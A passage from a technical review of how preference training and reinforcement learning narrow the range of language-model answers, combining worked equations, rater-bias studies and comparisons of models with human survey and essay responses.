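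He then trained a tiny model that writes three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, and succeeds if the first and last are the same. The model chose the last symbol based only on the middle one, so it could not represent the filtered model, which covers nine sequences. At β = 0.2 it put 97 per cent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222 combined, and at β = 0.1 it put the same share on 000 alone. The same model could represent more varied policies, but the one that best covered the nine sequences, measured by forward KL, succeeded only about 39 per cent of the time.

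This explanation is compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' analysis, because they assume a flexible model and Dymetman assumes a restricted one. It is uncertain which assumption better describes a large language model answering an open-ended question. Such a model seems well able to recommend four policies in fixed proportions, since it could name one policy in its opening sentence and then write the essay to match. Dymetman presents collapse under a small β as a qualitative prediction, not a theorem. He also reports that the tiny model collapsed at small β even when he gave it both earlier symbols as input, which allowed it to represent the optimum exactly. The training process must have caused that collapse.

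### How training moves between answers

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse that process in a simplified setting. They treat each kind of answer as a single option i with an adjustable number z_i, called a logit, and set its probability to p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_k). Training changes the logits continuously in the direction that raises the average reward r̄, with no penalty. Differentiating the average reward gives

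dz_i/dt = p_i (r_i − r̄) = p_i a_i

where a_i is the option's advantage. The factor p_i is there because the policy updates an option only as often as it samples it. Subtracting the equation for option j gives the theorem:

d/dt ln(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Suppose a model gives two acceptable answers with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, and an unacceptable answer with probability 0.4. Acceptable answers earn a reward of 1 and the unacceptable one earns 0, so the average reward is 0.6 and each acceptable answer has an advantage of 0.4. The more common answer's logit rises at a rate of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, while the less common answer's logit rises at 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The log of the ratio of their probabilities therefore grows at a rate of 0.08, even though both answers earn the same reward.

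Sinha and colleagues conclude that the ratio grows exponentially and that collapse is inevitable, whatever the exploration strategy, regularisation or optimisation algorithm. Solving their equation for this example gives much slower growth. Time is in arbitrary units that depend on the learning rate, and the last column assumes that the initial rate of 0.08 continues:

| Time | Common acceptable answer | Less common acceptable answer | Unacceptable answer | Ratio of acceptable answers | Ratio under exponential growth |
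|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 73% | 20% | 7% | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 91% | 9% | 0.6% | 10 | 6,000 |
| 1,000 | 97% | 3% | 0.05% | 32 | 10³⁵ |

The ratio between the two acceptable answers grows more slowly over time because an acceptable answer's advantage equals the share of unacceptable answers, which shrinks during training. The log of the ratio grows at a rate equal to that share times (p₁ − p₂). The share eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, and in the long run the ratio grows like the square root of time. The less common acceptable answer gains at first, peaking at about 23 per cent before it declines.

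With only two answers, whose rewards differ by Δ, the ratio of their probabilities still does not grow exponentially in this model. The log ratio grows at a rate of 2Δp₁p₂, which shrinks as the weaker answer disappears, so the ratio ends up growing in proportion to time. Using the natural policy gradient as the update rule would produce exponential growth, because it changes each logit by its advantage without the factor p_i. The log ratio would then grow at a constant rate equal to the reward gap, as the paper's abstract describes, but answers with equal rewards would keep their ratio. The drift between equally good answers therefore depends on the update rule as well as the objective.

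The word "inevitable" also needs qualifying. Under the rule that Sinha and colleagues analyse, the ratio in the example does eventually pass any limit, but this requires unequal starting shares and the continued presence of a lower-scoring answer. If the model gave only the two acceptable answers, both advantages would be zero and the ratio would not change, even if one answer were far more common. The theory supports the more cautious claim in a table at the end of the paper, which is only that probability-weighted updates contribute to collapse, including when rewards are equal.

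Their experiment suggests that the drift can be large in practice. In a small grid world, an agent could reach one goal by 35 paths and another by seven, and both goals gave the same reward. An agent trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus reached both goals early in training, but by the end it chose the first nearly 100 per cent of the time. A policy that used all 42 paths equally would have chosen it 83 per cent of the time. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often the outcome occurs, which cancels the factor p_i.

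If the groups are large, GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes only the speed of training in the worked example. It scales every update by the same amount, so the shares pass through the same sequence, and the ratio is still about 8 when unacceptable answers have fallen to 1 per cent. More importantly, a language model's answers share parameters, unlike those in the example, so an update that makes one minimum-wage essay more likely also affects other essays, including some that recommend education.

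### Reconciling the path with the optimum

Under a KL penalty, the optimum keeps the acceptable answers at their original ratio of 2. Yet the equation for training without a penalty drives the ratio upwards. Both results hold, because the penalty adds a force that brings the ratio back. Once unacceptable answers are negligible, this force reduces the log ratio at a rate of

2β p₁ p₂ [ ln(p₁/p₂) − ln 2 ]

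The pull back towards the original ratio is zero at that ratio, and it is weak when β is small. When the ratio has doubled from 2 to 4, the pull has a rate of 0.22β, or about 0.002 at β = 0.01, compared with an initial drift of 0.08 away from the original ratio. In the worked example, the ratio rises to between 3 and 4 at β = 0.1, and to about 9 at β = 0.01, before it starts to fall. At β = 0.01 the ratio takes hundreds of units of time to return, although the model has almost stopped giving unacceptable answers by about t = 60.

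A developer who stops training when the reward levels off could therefore stop near the point of greatest imbalance, with a model much narrower than the optimum. Without a penalty, the ratio never returns to its earlier value. Dymetman's unrestricted model may have collapsed for a similar reason, since he attributes the collapse to the steep gradient towards acceptable answers early in training.

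### Answers that training never samples

The equations so far average over all possible samples, but real training uses only a limited number of answers to each prompt. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (Gai, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens to correct answers that are not sampled. In its model, a developer samples answers once from the base model and gives a reward of 1 to the correct ones and 0 to every other answer, including correct answers that were not sampled. Training then finds the optimum for these estimated rewards under a KL penalty.

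They prove that training is more likely to raise the probability of a correct answer when the base model already gives that answer a higher probability. They call this selection bias. In the worked example, a sample of four answers misses the acceptable answer with a share of 0.4 in 13 per cent of cases, and the one with a share of 0.2 in 41 per cent. At β = 0.1, missing one answer while sampling the other changes the optimal ratio between them by a factor of 22,000. Larger samples help common positions much more than rare ones. With 64 answers, the chance of missing a position with a share of 0.2 is less than one in a million, but a position with a share of 0.01 is still absent more than half the time.

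Gai and colleagues describe a second bias, reinforcement bias, which applies even when every correct answer is known during training. Each correct answer gains probability in proportion to the probability it already had. In the worked example, removing the unacceptable answer raises the shares from 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.67 and 0.33. The more common answer gains twice as much as the other, but the ratio between them remains 2. This is the ratio-preserving optimum described in different terms. Their paper's measure of diversity would not change, because it depends only on how probability is divided among correct answers. Of the two biases, only selection bias reduces variety among acceptable answers.

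GRPO samples new answers throughout training, so a position missing from one group may appear in the next. But the acceptable answers that did appear gain probability, partly from the missing position, which makes it more likely to be missing again. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) describes the same kind of self-reinforcing loop. The objective does not depend on how probability is divided among correct answers, so it does nothing to reverse a chance imbalance, and later updates can enlarge it. Even two equally good answers that start with equal shares can therefore end up with unequal shares by chance, provided that some groups still contain a lower-scoring answer.

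## What human raters and reward models favour

Training can nearly eliminate an answer whose reward is only slightly lower than another's, so its effect on answers to open-ended questions depends heavily on whether equally defensible answers receive equal rewards. Ratings data suggest that they often do not, and that some of the differences favour answers that were already common.

### Ratings from 25 people per answer

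Most preference datasets have too few ratings per answer, often only three, to show how much people disagree. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 per answer for *Artificial Hivemind*, a paper whose main finding is that different models answer open-ended queries in similar ways. Their dataset, Infinity-Chat, contains about 26,000 such queries that people had sent to a chatbot. For the ratings, they used 50 prompts with 15 answers each. Twenty-five people rated each answer from 1 to 5, giving 18,750 ratings, and 25 people judged each of ten pairs of answers per prompt, giving 12,500 comparisons.

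Raters often disagreed about which answer was better. The entropy of their choices was high for most pairs, and on some pairs they divided almost evenly among all the options. Entropy can overstate the disagreement, because raters could express a strong or a weak preference, and people who favour the same answer may differ in how strongly they do so. Jiang and colleagues therefore also used a simpler measure:

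1 − [ max(C₁, C₂) + 0.5 C_tie ] / C_total

C₁ and C₂ are the numbers of raters who preferred each answer, and C_tie is the number who rated them equal. If 12 people prefer one answer, nine prefer the other and four call it a tie, disagreement is 0.44. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when raters split evenly or when all 25 rate the answers equal. If raters split evenly, a model that has narrowed to one answer gives half of them the answer they like less. This doesn't happen when they all call it a tie, because they like both answers equally.

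Jiang and colleagues compared the average human ratings with automatic scores from six leading reward models, four judge models and 56 ordinary language models, which scored an answer by the probability they assigned to it. All three kinds of score tracked human ratings less well among answers that people rated as similar in quality, and among those they disagreed about. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models score equally good answers differently, so training overvalues one of them.

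Part of this drop is a statistical effect. If a reward model's errors are as large as the real differences in quality between answers, its scores have a correlation of 0.71 with human ratings. Among answers whose quality varies half as much, the correlation falls to 0.45, even though the errors are the same size. Disagreement among raters also lowers the correlation, because an average of 25 ratings is less precise when the ratings are widely spread. The results therefore do not show that reward models make larger errors on disputed answers. But ordinary errors are enough to cause narrowing, because they create reward gaps between answers that people value equally.

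### A preference for typical text

If these gaps were random, they would favour common and rare answers alike. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, a paper that also introduces a prompting method, argue that they are partly systematic. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have met before, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference for conventional text "typicality bias", and model it as

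r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

where r_true is the answer's real merit. The base model's probability for the answer, π_ref(y), serves as a measure of how typical the text is, and α is the strength of the bias.

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to predict which answer people had rated more helpful from the difference in average log probability per token. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An answer that was more typical than the other by one standard deviation of the log-probability difference had a 59 or 60 per cent chance of being rated more helpful. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for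 correctness gave lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

Answers with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity or completeness, and clear writing may be more predictable, so α could partly measure real quality. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in four other preference datasets, where base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in roughly 54 to 62 per cent of pairs. This evidence is weaker because they could not match those pairs for correctness, and in two of the datasets language models supplied some or all of the labels.

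Putting the biased reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · e^(r_true(y)/β)

When two answers have equal merit, the bias favours the more typical one, because training raises the ratio of their probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent is 6.7. Even if all four options in the inequality question had equal merit, a model that initially answered with a single letter, in the survey's proportions, would go from choosing the minimum wage 55 per cent of the time to 99.9 per cent.

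For longer answers, this exponent is far too large. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log probability per token, but the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. The two are the same for a single letter, but for a 200-token essay the exponent would be only about 1.03. The measured odds give a better idea of the effect's size. A difference of one standard deviation corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.35, so at β = 0.1 the optimum multiplies the probability ratio of two equally good essays that far apart by about 33.

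The HelpSteer result concerns text in general, and a preference for familiar wording need not favour any particular position. A writer can defend an unusual policy in plain, predictable prose. The bias would reduce perspective diversity if essays for less common positions were also less predictable. This is plausible, but the estimate of α does not test it. Zhang and colleagues also derive the link to narrowing from the formula and did not train a model on ratings with the bias removed.

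### Common arguments in public debates

In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested whether automatic evaluators prefer common arguments. They used essays written by invited contributors for *New York Times* debates and essays by five language models on the same questions. A language model extracted each essay's main argument and judged how far the arguments in a debate overlapped. An argument counted as shared if another essay from the same group, human or model, made substantially the same argument, and as unique otherwise.

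The researchers compared shared and unique arguments in 102 debates that contained both kinds, using model essays from a prompt that asked for varied responses. Across 140 debates, they also compared 550 pairs of human and model essays that made the same main argument. The six evaluators were two general reward models, two judge models that assess overall response quality, a judge model that scores 15 aspects of argument quality, and a reward model for creative writing. The table gives the percentage of debates in which each evaluator favoured the shared argument or the model's version. "n.s." marks results that did not differ significantly from an even split.

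| Evaluator | Shared over unique, human essays | Shared over unique, model essays | Model over human, main argument only | Model over human, full essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 74.7 | 72.3 | 84.3 | 100 |
| ArmoRM | 67.0 | 66.3 | 77.5 | 100 |
| MT-Bench judge | 64.3 | 69.4 | 86.9 | 89.3 |
| WildBench judge | 70.3 | 64.0 | not tested | 89.5 |
| Argument-quality judge | 62.0 | 63.7 | 62.7 | 96.2 |
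| Creative-writing reward model | 59.3 (n.s.) | 61.8 | 55.0 (n.s.) | 50.7 (n.s.) |

The preference for shared arguments appears among human essays as well as model essays, so a liking for machine-written prose cannot fully explain it. But common arguments may be better answers. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, one writer argued that religious purification rituals are mainly a search for the sacred. An evaluator could reasonably score this lower for relevance, whether or not anyone else had made the argument. Kim and colleagues caution that they measured diversity, not quality. Their percentages are also shares of debates rather than sizes of reward gaps, so they do not show how strongly training would favour the shared arguments.

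Both essays in each pair make the same argument, so the preference for model-written essays concerns how that argument is developed. This preference could make supporting reasons and style less varied even if the mix of recommendations stayed the same. All six evaluators are automatic. The two general reward models were trained largely on human preferences, but the results do not show that people would make the same choices.

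### Pooling raters into one score

Broadly acceptable answers can also earn higher rewards because of how preference training combines raters' judgements. A standard reward model receives the prompt and the answers but no information about who chose between them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this missing information "hidden context". They prove that the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair is compared equally often, and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

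Suppose raters compare equally good essays on three of the options for reducing inequality. Sixty per cent of them rank the minimum wage first, education second and the tax cut third. The other 40 per cent rank education first, the tax cut second and the minimum wage third. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to their choices gives the scores in the last column, with the minimum wage's score set to zero.

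| Answer | Preferred to minimum wage | Preferred to education | Preferred to tax cut | Borda count | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | – | 60% | 60% | 0.60 | 0 |
| Education | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Tax cut | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | −1.24 |

Education gets the highest reward because nobody ranks it last, although 60 per cent of raters prefer the minimum wage to it. If the reference model gave the three answers equally often, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 would put about 95 per cent of its probability on education and almost none on the tax cut.

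The result also depends on which answers raters see. If the comparisons had not included the tax cut, the minimum wage would have led education by ln(60/40), or 0.41. The answers in a comparison often come from language models, so the positions that models already favour may determine which alternatives an answer is compared with.

A pooled score also loses information about how much each answer matters to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose customers mostly come from high-income families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot is trained to mention it less. Some students then miss information they need to pay for college, for the sake of a small convenience to the majority. The researchers prove that no method using only comparisons can always identify the answer with the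 highest average benefit. They also warn that giving more weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

Raters get tired, misread answers and sometimes click at random. If most disagreement comes from such mistakes, a reward model trained on enough comparisons should average it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the random error in judging each answer is independent and follows the same well-behaved distribution, the fitted scores rank answers by their average value to raters. Random clicks also move every split between raters closer to 50–50, which shrinks the reward gaps between answers, so with unlimited data this kind of noise would reduce narrowing.

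When data is limited, even small errors in the estimated reward can strongly favour one answer. If raters are evenly divided between two answers, 25 comparisons estimate the reward gap with a standard error of 0.4. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, a spurious gap of that size changes the ratio of the answers' probabilities by a factor of 55. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 1,600 comparisons. A reward model needs fewer comparisons per pair because it also learns from other prompts, but its remaining errors usually stay fixed while the policy trains. The same essay therefore gets the same mistaken score each time, and sampling more answers does not average the error away.

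*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that typicality bias and differences in values persist as preference datasets grow, and that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve a bias towards conventional answers. The paper also reports that whether answers narrow depends on the model and dataset, and that some models produce more varied answers than their target data.

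One experiment shows how much disagreement can come from raters applying different standards. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which raters judged some comparisons on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They trained a reward model that predicts a range of possible scores for each answer. The text of the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77 per cent for the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent for the two combined.

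In that case, the researchers already knew that the comparisons followed two standards. With ordinary ratings, a wide range of scores could reflect either conflicting values or careless rating. Infinity-Chat cannot be used to tell which explanation is right for value-laden questions, because 58 per cent of its queries ask for creative content, where people may disagree mainly about taste. Asking the same raters to judge the same answers again some weeks later would be a more direct test. Careless ratings would often change, while those based on moral or political convictions would mostly stay the same.

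## What released models show

If reward training makes common answers more common, released models should give a narrower range of answers than people do. Several research groups have compared models' answers with people's, first on survey questions and later on free text.

### Survey questions

Narrowing is easiest to check for with survey questions, because the options are fixed and pollsters have recorded how people divide among them. Two influential tests from 2023 compare models' answers with survey results. OpinionQA, by Santurkar and colleagues, uses American opinion surveys, and GlobalOpinionQA, by Durmus and colleagues, extends the comparison across countries. Nie, Omoomi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSPECTRA*, summarise both as finding that RLHF concentrates a model's probability on a few answers. According to Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole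 sea*, Santurkar and colleagues also found that models asked to answer as a member of a particular group still failed to match that group's answers.

*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) mainly proposes a training method, but it also makes a similar comparison with more recent models. It tests the pretrained version and the developer's post-trained assistant version of Gemma 3 12B (Google), Qwen3 14B (Alibaba) and Llama 3.1 8B (Meta).

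The researchers described the setting of each question, gave no example answers, and recorded the probability that the model assigned to each valid option. They rescaled these probabilities to sum to one and compared them with the target shares using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ D_KL(P ‖ M) + ½ D_KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½(P + Q)

P and Q are the two sets of shares. The divergence is zero when they match and, unlike the KL divergence, stays finite when an option has zero probability in one of them. A model that recommends the minimum wage 99 per cent of the time would have a divergence from the inequality survey of 0.17 using natural logarithms, or 0.24 using base 2.

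Each cell in the table gives the average divergence for the pretrained model, followed by the average for the post-trained one.

| What the model had to match | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| International opinion surveys | 0.094 → 0.270 | 0.088 → 0.274 | 0.108 → 0.163 |
| Views on political questions | 0.147 → 0.436 | 0.127 → 0.434 | 0.155 → 0.242 |
| Personality questionnaire | 0.126 → 0.347 | 0.093 → 0.405 | 0.087 → 0.131 |
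| Interest in particular books | 0.063 → 0.328 | 0.088 → 0.344 | 0.061 → 0.247 |
| Film reviews | 0.032 → 0.134 | 0.028 → 0.122 | 0.035 → 0.086 |
| Guesses in a number game | 0.049 → 0.138 | 0.043 → 0.131 | 0.060 → 0.094 |
| Random draws from an urn | 0.071 → 0.185 | 0.059 → 0.198 | 0.124 → 0.086 |

The divergence was higher after post-training in 20 of the 21 comparisons, and the overall average rose from 0.083 to 0.228. On the opinion surveys, post-trained Gemma and Qwen diverged more from the public, on average, than the model that nearly always recommends the minimum wage diverged from the inequality survey. Divergence increased much less for Llama.

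A high divergence could mean that a model's answers are too concentrated or that they favour the wrong options. Sorensen and colleagues think concentration accounts for much of the increase, and results from the urn task support this. Opinions play no part in that task, yet the divergence for Gemma and Qwen roughly tripled there too.

A second experiment shows the concentration more directly. The researchers gave each model some of one person's answers to the World Values Survey, an international study of social and political attitudes, and asked it to predict the next answer. The post-trained Gemma's top choice was right almost as often as the pretrained model's (40.4 per cent of the time compared with 42.1 per cent), but it often gave the person's actual answer a probability near zero. Its loss, the average of −ln p where p is the probability given to the actual answer, was 4.10, compared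 with 1.50 for the pretrained model. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 1.7 per cent and 22 per cent. Qwen showed the same pattern, while Llama's loss rose only from 1.57 to 1.76.

These results make the pretrained models look better than they are in one respect, because the rescaling hides that only about half of their probability went to valid options. The rest went to other text. The trade-off between validity and variety is clearer on 22 generation tasks whose answers a program can check. Given only a description of the task, the pretrained models gave valid answers less than 20 per cent of the time, but more than 40 per cent of their valid answers were distinct. The post-trained models gave valid answers more than 70 per cent of the time, but in 100 attempts Gemma and Qwen averaged only five or six different valid answers, while Llama averaged 24.

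### Similar answers to open requests

Most users type a request instead of choosing from a list. Jiang and colleagues, who collected the Infinity-Chat ratings, also measured the similarity of models' answers to such requests. They sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended queries from the dataset, using a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.9. They tested more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail.

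In 79 per cent of the 2,500 combinations of model and query, the average embedding similarity between the model's 50 answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Some shared whole phrases. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing a range of phone cases. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, although this is less surprising because they have the same developer.

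The best-known example in the paper is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the answers from 25 models in two dimensions and saw two main clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines these results, partly using data that Jiang and colleagues shared. The researchers put the same request to 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, most of them newer, and had a language model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 per cent of answers and a weaver in only 13.6 per cent, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket. In the shared data from 43 models, a river appeared in 90.2 per cent of answers and weaving in 3.3 per cent. The answers therefore have one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rarer ones, rather than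 two clusters.

This correction barely weakens the case for narrowing. Much of the tail comes from 132 answers that list several metaphors for the user to choose from, which five of the 15 models tend to do. Among the 617 answers that give a single metaphor, 85.1 per cent use a river, and the effective number of metaphors is 1.9 instead of 6.2. Whether to exclude the lists depends on which kind of variety matters. An answer that offers several metaphors is a small example of Overton pluralism, because one user sees several alternatives at once.

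Answers from the same model varied less for time than for any of the other 11 topics the researchers chose in advance, which included love, silence and the internet. Across all 12 topics, the most common idea accounted for an average of 48 per cent of the answers that the labelling model could classify, and the effective number of ideas averaged 3.3.

The similarity threshold of 0.8 is a weaker part of the original evidence. Two answers to the same prompt share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. The researchers found that pairs expressing different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs exceeded 0.8, depending on whether a language model or a clustering algorithm was used to identify different ideas. In Jiang and colleagues' data, 61 per cent of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant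 to increase variety. That share is 1.9 to 3.1 times as large, so the similarity found even between different ideas accounts for a good part of the result but not all of it.

Neither paper compares models with people on these requests. The river is among the oldest human metaphors for time, so a model that had learned human usage perfectly might also use it most often. The researchers tried to collect human answers but did not use them, because they suspected that language models had written most of them. The best available comparison is in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, which found that different models' answers were more alike than different people's, but by much less than a similarity of 0.8 seems to imply.

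The pattern persists in newer models. Across the 12 topics, answers from the same model in the newer group had an average similarity of 0.805, in line with the original report. But metaphors and adverts are mostly matters of taste, and a model could repeat itself on those while giving varied answers about politics.

### Essays on public debates

Kim and colleagues built a collection of essays to compare people with models on contested questions. It contains 1,039 essays by invited writers in 195 *New York Times* debates, plus 448 longer essays from 61 forums in the *Boston Review*, an American magazine of ideas. Their tests of automatic evaluators also drew on the *New York Times* essays. Five models wrote essays on the same questions: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7. In the main comparison, each model saw only the question.

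As in the evaluator tests, a judge model extracted and compared the essays' main arguments. It counted an argument as unique if no other essay in its group made a matching one. Language models can be poor at this kind of task. Nie and colleagues found that leading models tend to overestimate the number of opinions in a passage, but here the judge agreed with each of two human annotators on 93 per cent of 100 test pairs.

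| Measure | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Unique main arguments, *New York Times* | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Unique main arguments, *Boston Review* | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Unique supporting points, *New York Times* | 41.0% | 9.1% |
| Unique supporting points, *Boston Review* | 42.2% | 16.3% |

In the debate on whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, for example, all five models argued that people should keep up essential hygiene but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers said much the same. Others argued that standards of cleanliness differ between cultures, or that social factors in the 19th century started the obsession and advertising sustained it.

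A model can write any number of essays, and larger groups have more chances of a match, so the comparison is fair only if the groups are the same size. Kim and colleagues therefore calculated the expected share of unique arguments in samples of equal size, with at most five arguments from each group. Suppose nine people each write one argument for a debate, and two of them write the same one. A random sample of five that includes one of those two has a 50% chance of also including the other, so each counts as half unique.

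The two groups are still not fully comparable, even with equal numbers, because each person contributes one essay while each model contributes a "representative" argument chosen from several essays, which discards the variety within each model. For example, suppose all five models make the same argument in 60 per cent of their essays and a different, unmatched argument in each of the rest. If the representative is each model's most common argument, all five will match and none will be unique. If the researchers instead drew one essay at random from each model, about 42 per cent of the arguments would be unique. The 3.4 per cent therefore shows that different companies' models have nearly the same typical argument, but the share of unusual arguments among those a user might receive could be higher.

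The human figure may also be higher than it would be for a random sample of the public, because editors who organise a debate have good reason to invite people who will say different things, and each writer brings particular expertise. The comparison is still relevant for readers who might otherwise turn to a newspaper debate, but it doesn't measure the range of opinion in a population.

Kim and colleagues also compared essays' supporting points, a check that depends less on which position an essay takes. They selected 16 *New York Times* debates in which at least three people and all five models had made substantially the same main argument. Even then, 41.0 per cent of the people's supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1 per cent of the models'. People more often cited a specific case, such as the damage from Hurricane Sandy, while models relied on general principles and unnamed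 research. If the judge counts only equivalent points as matches, the figures rise to 94.9 per cent for people and 60.6 per cent for models, but the gap between them hardly changes.

Across 97 debates with two clear sides, 56.1 per cent of the models' essays supported the proposition and 34.5 per cent opposed it, compared with 49.7 and 43.1 per cent of the human essays. These totals cannot show whether a model varies its answer to any one question, because a model that always supported some propositions and always opposed others could also look balanced overall. Models took a strong stance in 63.4 per cent of essays, compared with 76.1 per cent for people.

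The models' weaker stances complicate the comparison of main arguments. In a debate about what is lost and gained as Silicon Valley shapes Washington, all five models wrote that technology companies could modernise public services but threatened democratic accountability. The method counts this as one argument repeated five times. Yet each essay mentions both a benefit and a danger, and might give its reader a broader view than a one-sided human essay. Kim and colleagues measured variety across essays, not the range of views within each one.

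The *New York Times* series ended in 2018, so some of its debates may have been in the models' training data. Kim and colleagues therefore looked separately at six *Boston Review* forums published between May 2025 and February 2026. In these, 84.0 per cent of human main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6 per cent of the models'. The gap is still large, but six forums is a small sample, and some were published before some models' training data ended.

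### Differences between people and random variation

A count of distinct answers doesn't show why the answers vary. People may answer a question differently because they hold different views or because each of them is unsure and guesses. A model sampled repeatedly could imitate the variety that comes from guessing without representing any differences in outlook. Murthy and colleagues tried to separate the two sources of variation by comparing how much answers vary between people with how much one person's answers vary.

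Their first test used associations between words and colours. In an earlier experiment, people had twice chosen the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". The researchers created 150 simulated people for each model and condition, by varying the prompt or the sampling temperature, and asked each of them twice as well. Their score for a word is the average, over all subjects, of

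|ΔE_internal − ΔE_population| / √2

where ΔE_internal is the perceived difference between one subject's two choices and ΔE_population is the average difference between the choices of different subjects. The score is meant to be low if everyone shares the same associations and high if people have stable associations that differ from one another.

People scored 15.82, and every model scored lower. The researchers compared five pairs of seven-billion-parameter models, each pair having one version with preference training and one without. The preference-trained versions scored about 0.5 lower on average, a difference that is statistically significant but small next to the human score. The two Gemma models were an exception when the researchers varied the temperature.

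The formula does not completely separate the two kinds of variation. If every subject chose at random between the same two colours, 100 units apart, the choices would differ by 0 or 100 within each subject and by about 50 on average between subjects. The score would be about 35, higher than the human one, even though all the subjects would be alike. The low scores are therefore stronger evidence that the models' answers vary little than that the simulated individuals are not distinct.

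In the second test, people and language models judged which of two things was more similar to a third, for example whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A statistical model then estimated the probability that each group held more than one concept of each animal or politician. Among people, this probability averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Most language models scored well below both figures, although a few without preference training matched the human level. Preference training was associated with a 0.08 drop in the probability.

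People's concepts of politicians varied much more than their concepts of animals, but the models' scores were usually about the same for both, or slightly lower for politicians. Murthy and colleagues speculate that developers may pay more attention to political subjects in preference training. This comparison is the result most relevant to value-laden questions, but it comes from small models that are now several years old, and the researchers excluded some for giving too many invalid answers.

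### What could have caused the pattern

None of these comparisons shows which training step is responsible. Sorensen and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, which can include supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Murthy and colleagues came closer to isolating preference training, but several of their pairs differed in other ways. For instance, different organisations fine-tuned Mistral-Instruct and Zephyr-Mistral from the same base model, so any difference between the two could come from the example answers each organisation used rather than from preference training.

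The similarity between different companies' models is even harder to explain, because they may share training data as well as training methods. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may use overlapping data sources, or that one model's output may end up in another's training data. For example, other language models wrote many of the answers used to fine-tune Olmo 3. Two models could therefore learn to write the same balanced essay about cleanliness from similar examples, without any reward favouring it.

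Pretraining may also contribute. If most of the metaphors for time in human writing involve rivers, a model that reproduces those proportions will usually mention a river even before post-training. To separate these explanations, researchers need to test versions of the same model saved after each stage of training, using the same prompts and sampling settings.

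## At which training stage variety is lost

Comparisons of checkpoints (versions of one model saved during training) give conflicting results. The first controlled comparison points to RLHF, but in the most detailed recent one, most of the loss of variety happens during supervised fine-tuning.

### Supervised tuning and RLHF on summaries

In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, on about 120,000 Reddit posts paired with summaries written by people. They then trained the fine-tuned model further using a reward model fitted to about 64,000 human comparisons of summaries, with a KL penalty of β = 0.05. The model from each stage wrote 16 summaries for each of 500 posts at a temperature of 1.

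GPT-4 rated the RLHF model's summaries as better, but they varied much less in wording and embedding distance. Even its summaries of different posts were slightly more alike. Contradiction scores did not differ meaningfully, as expected, since two good summaries of the same post should not contradict each other. Strengthening the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to its more varied starting point, reduced both quality and variety.

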